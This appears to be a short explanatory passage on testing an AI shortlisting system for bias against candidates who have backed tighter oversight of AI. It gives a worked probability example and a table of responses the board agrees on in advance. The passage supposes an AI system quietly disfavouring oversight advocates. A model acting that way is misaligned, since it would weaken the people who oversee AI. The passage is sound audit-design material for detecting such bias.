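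It is reasonable to worry about a gap of ten percentage points in shortlisting rates. Suppose half of all candidates have backed tighter oversight of AI, and the system shortlists 50% of them and 60% of the others. If the committee picks at random from the shortlists, the others have a 61% chance of filling most of the nine seats, compared with 50% if the system shortlisted both groups at the same rate.

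With 390 profiles in each group, Northfield might agree on these responses:

| Measured gap | Range it is consistent with | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −6 to 8 points | Keep using the list and test again after the next update |
| 5 points | −2 to 12 points | Test more profiles before the next search |
| 10 points | 3 to 17 points | Stop using the system to rank candidates until someone finds the cause |

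A 5-point gap is too uncertain to show a preference, but there could still be one large enough to matter. If no response had been agreed beforehand, a board that liked its AI system could call that result a pass.
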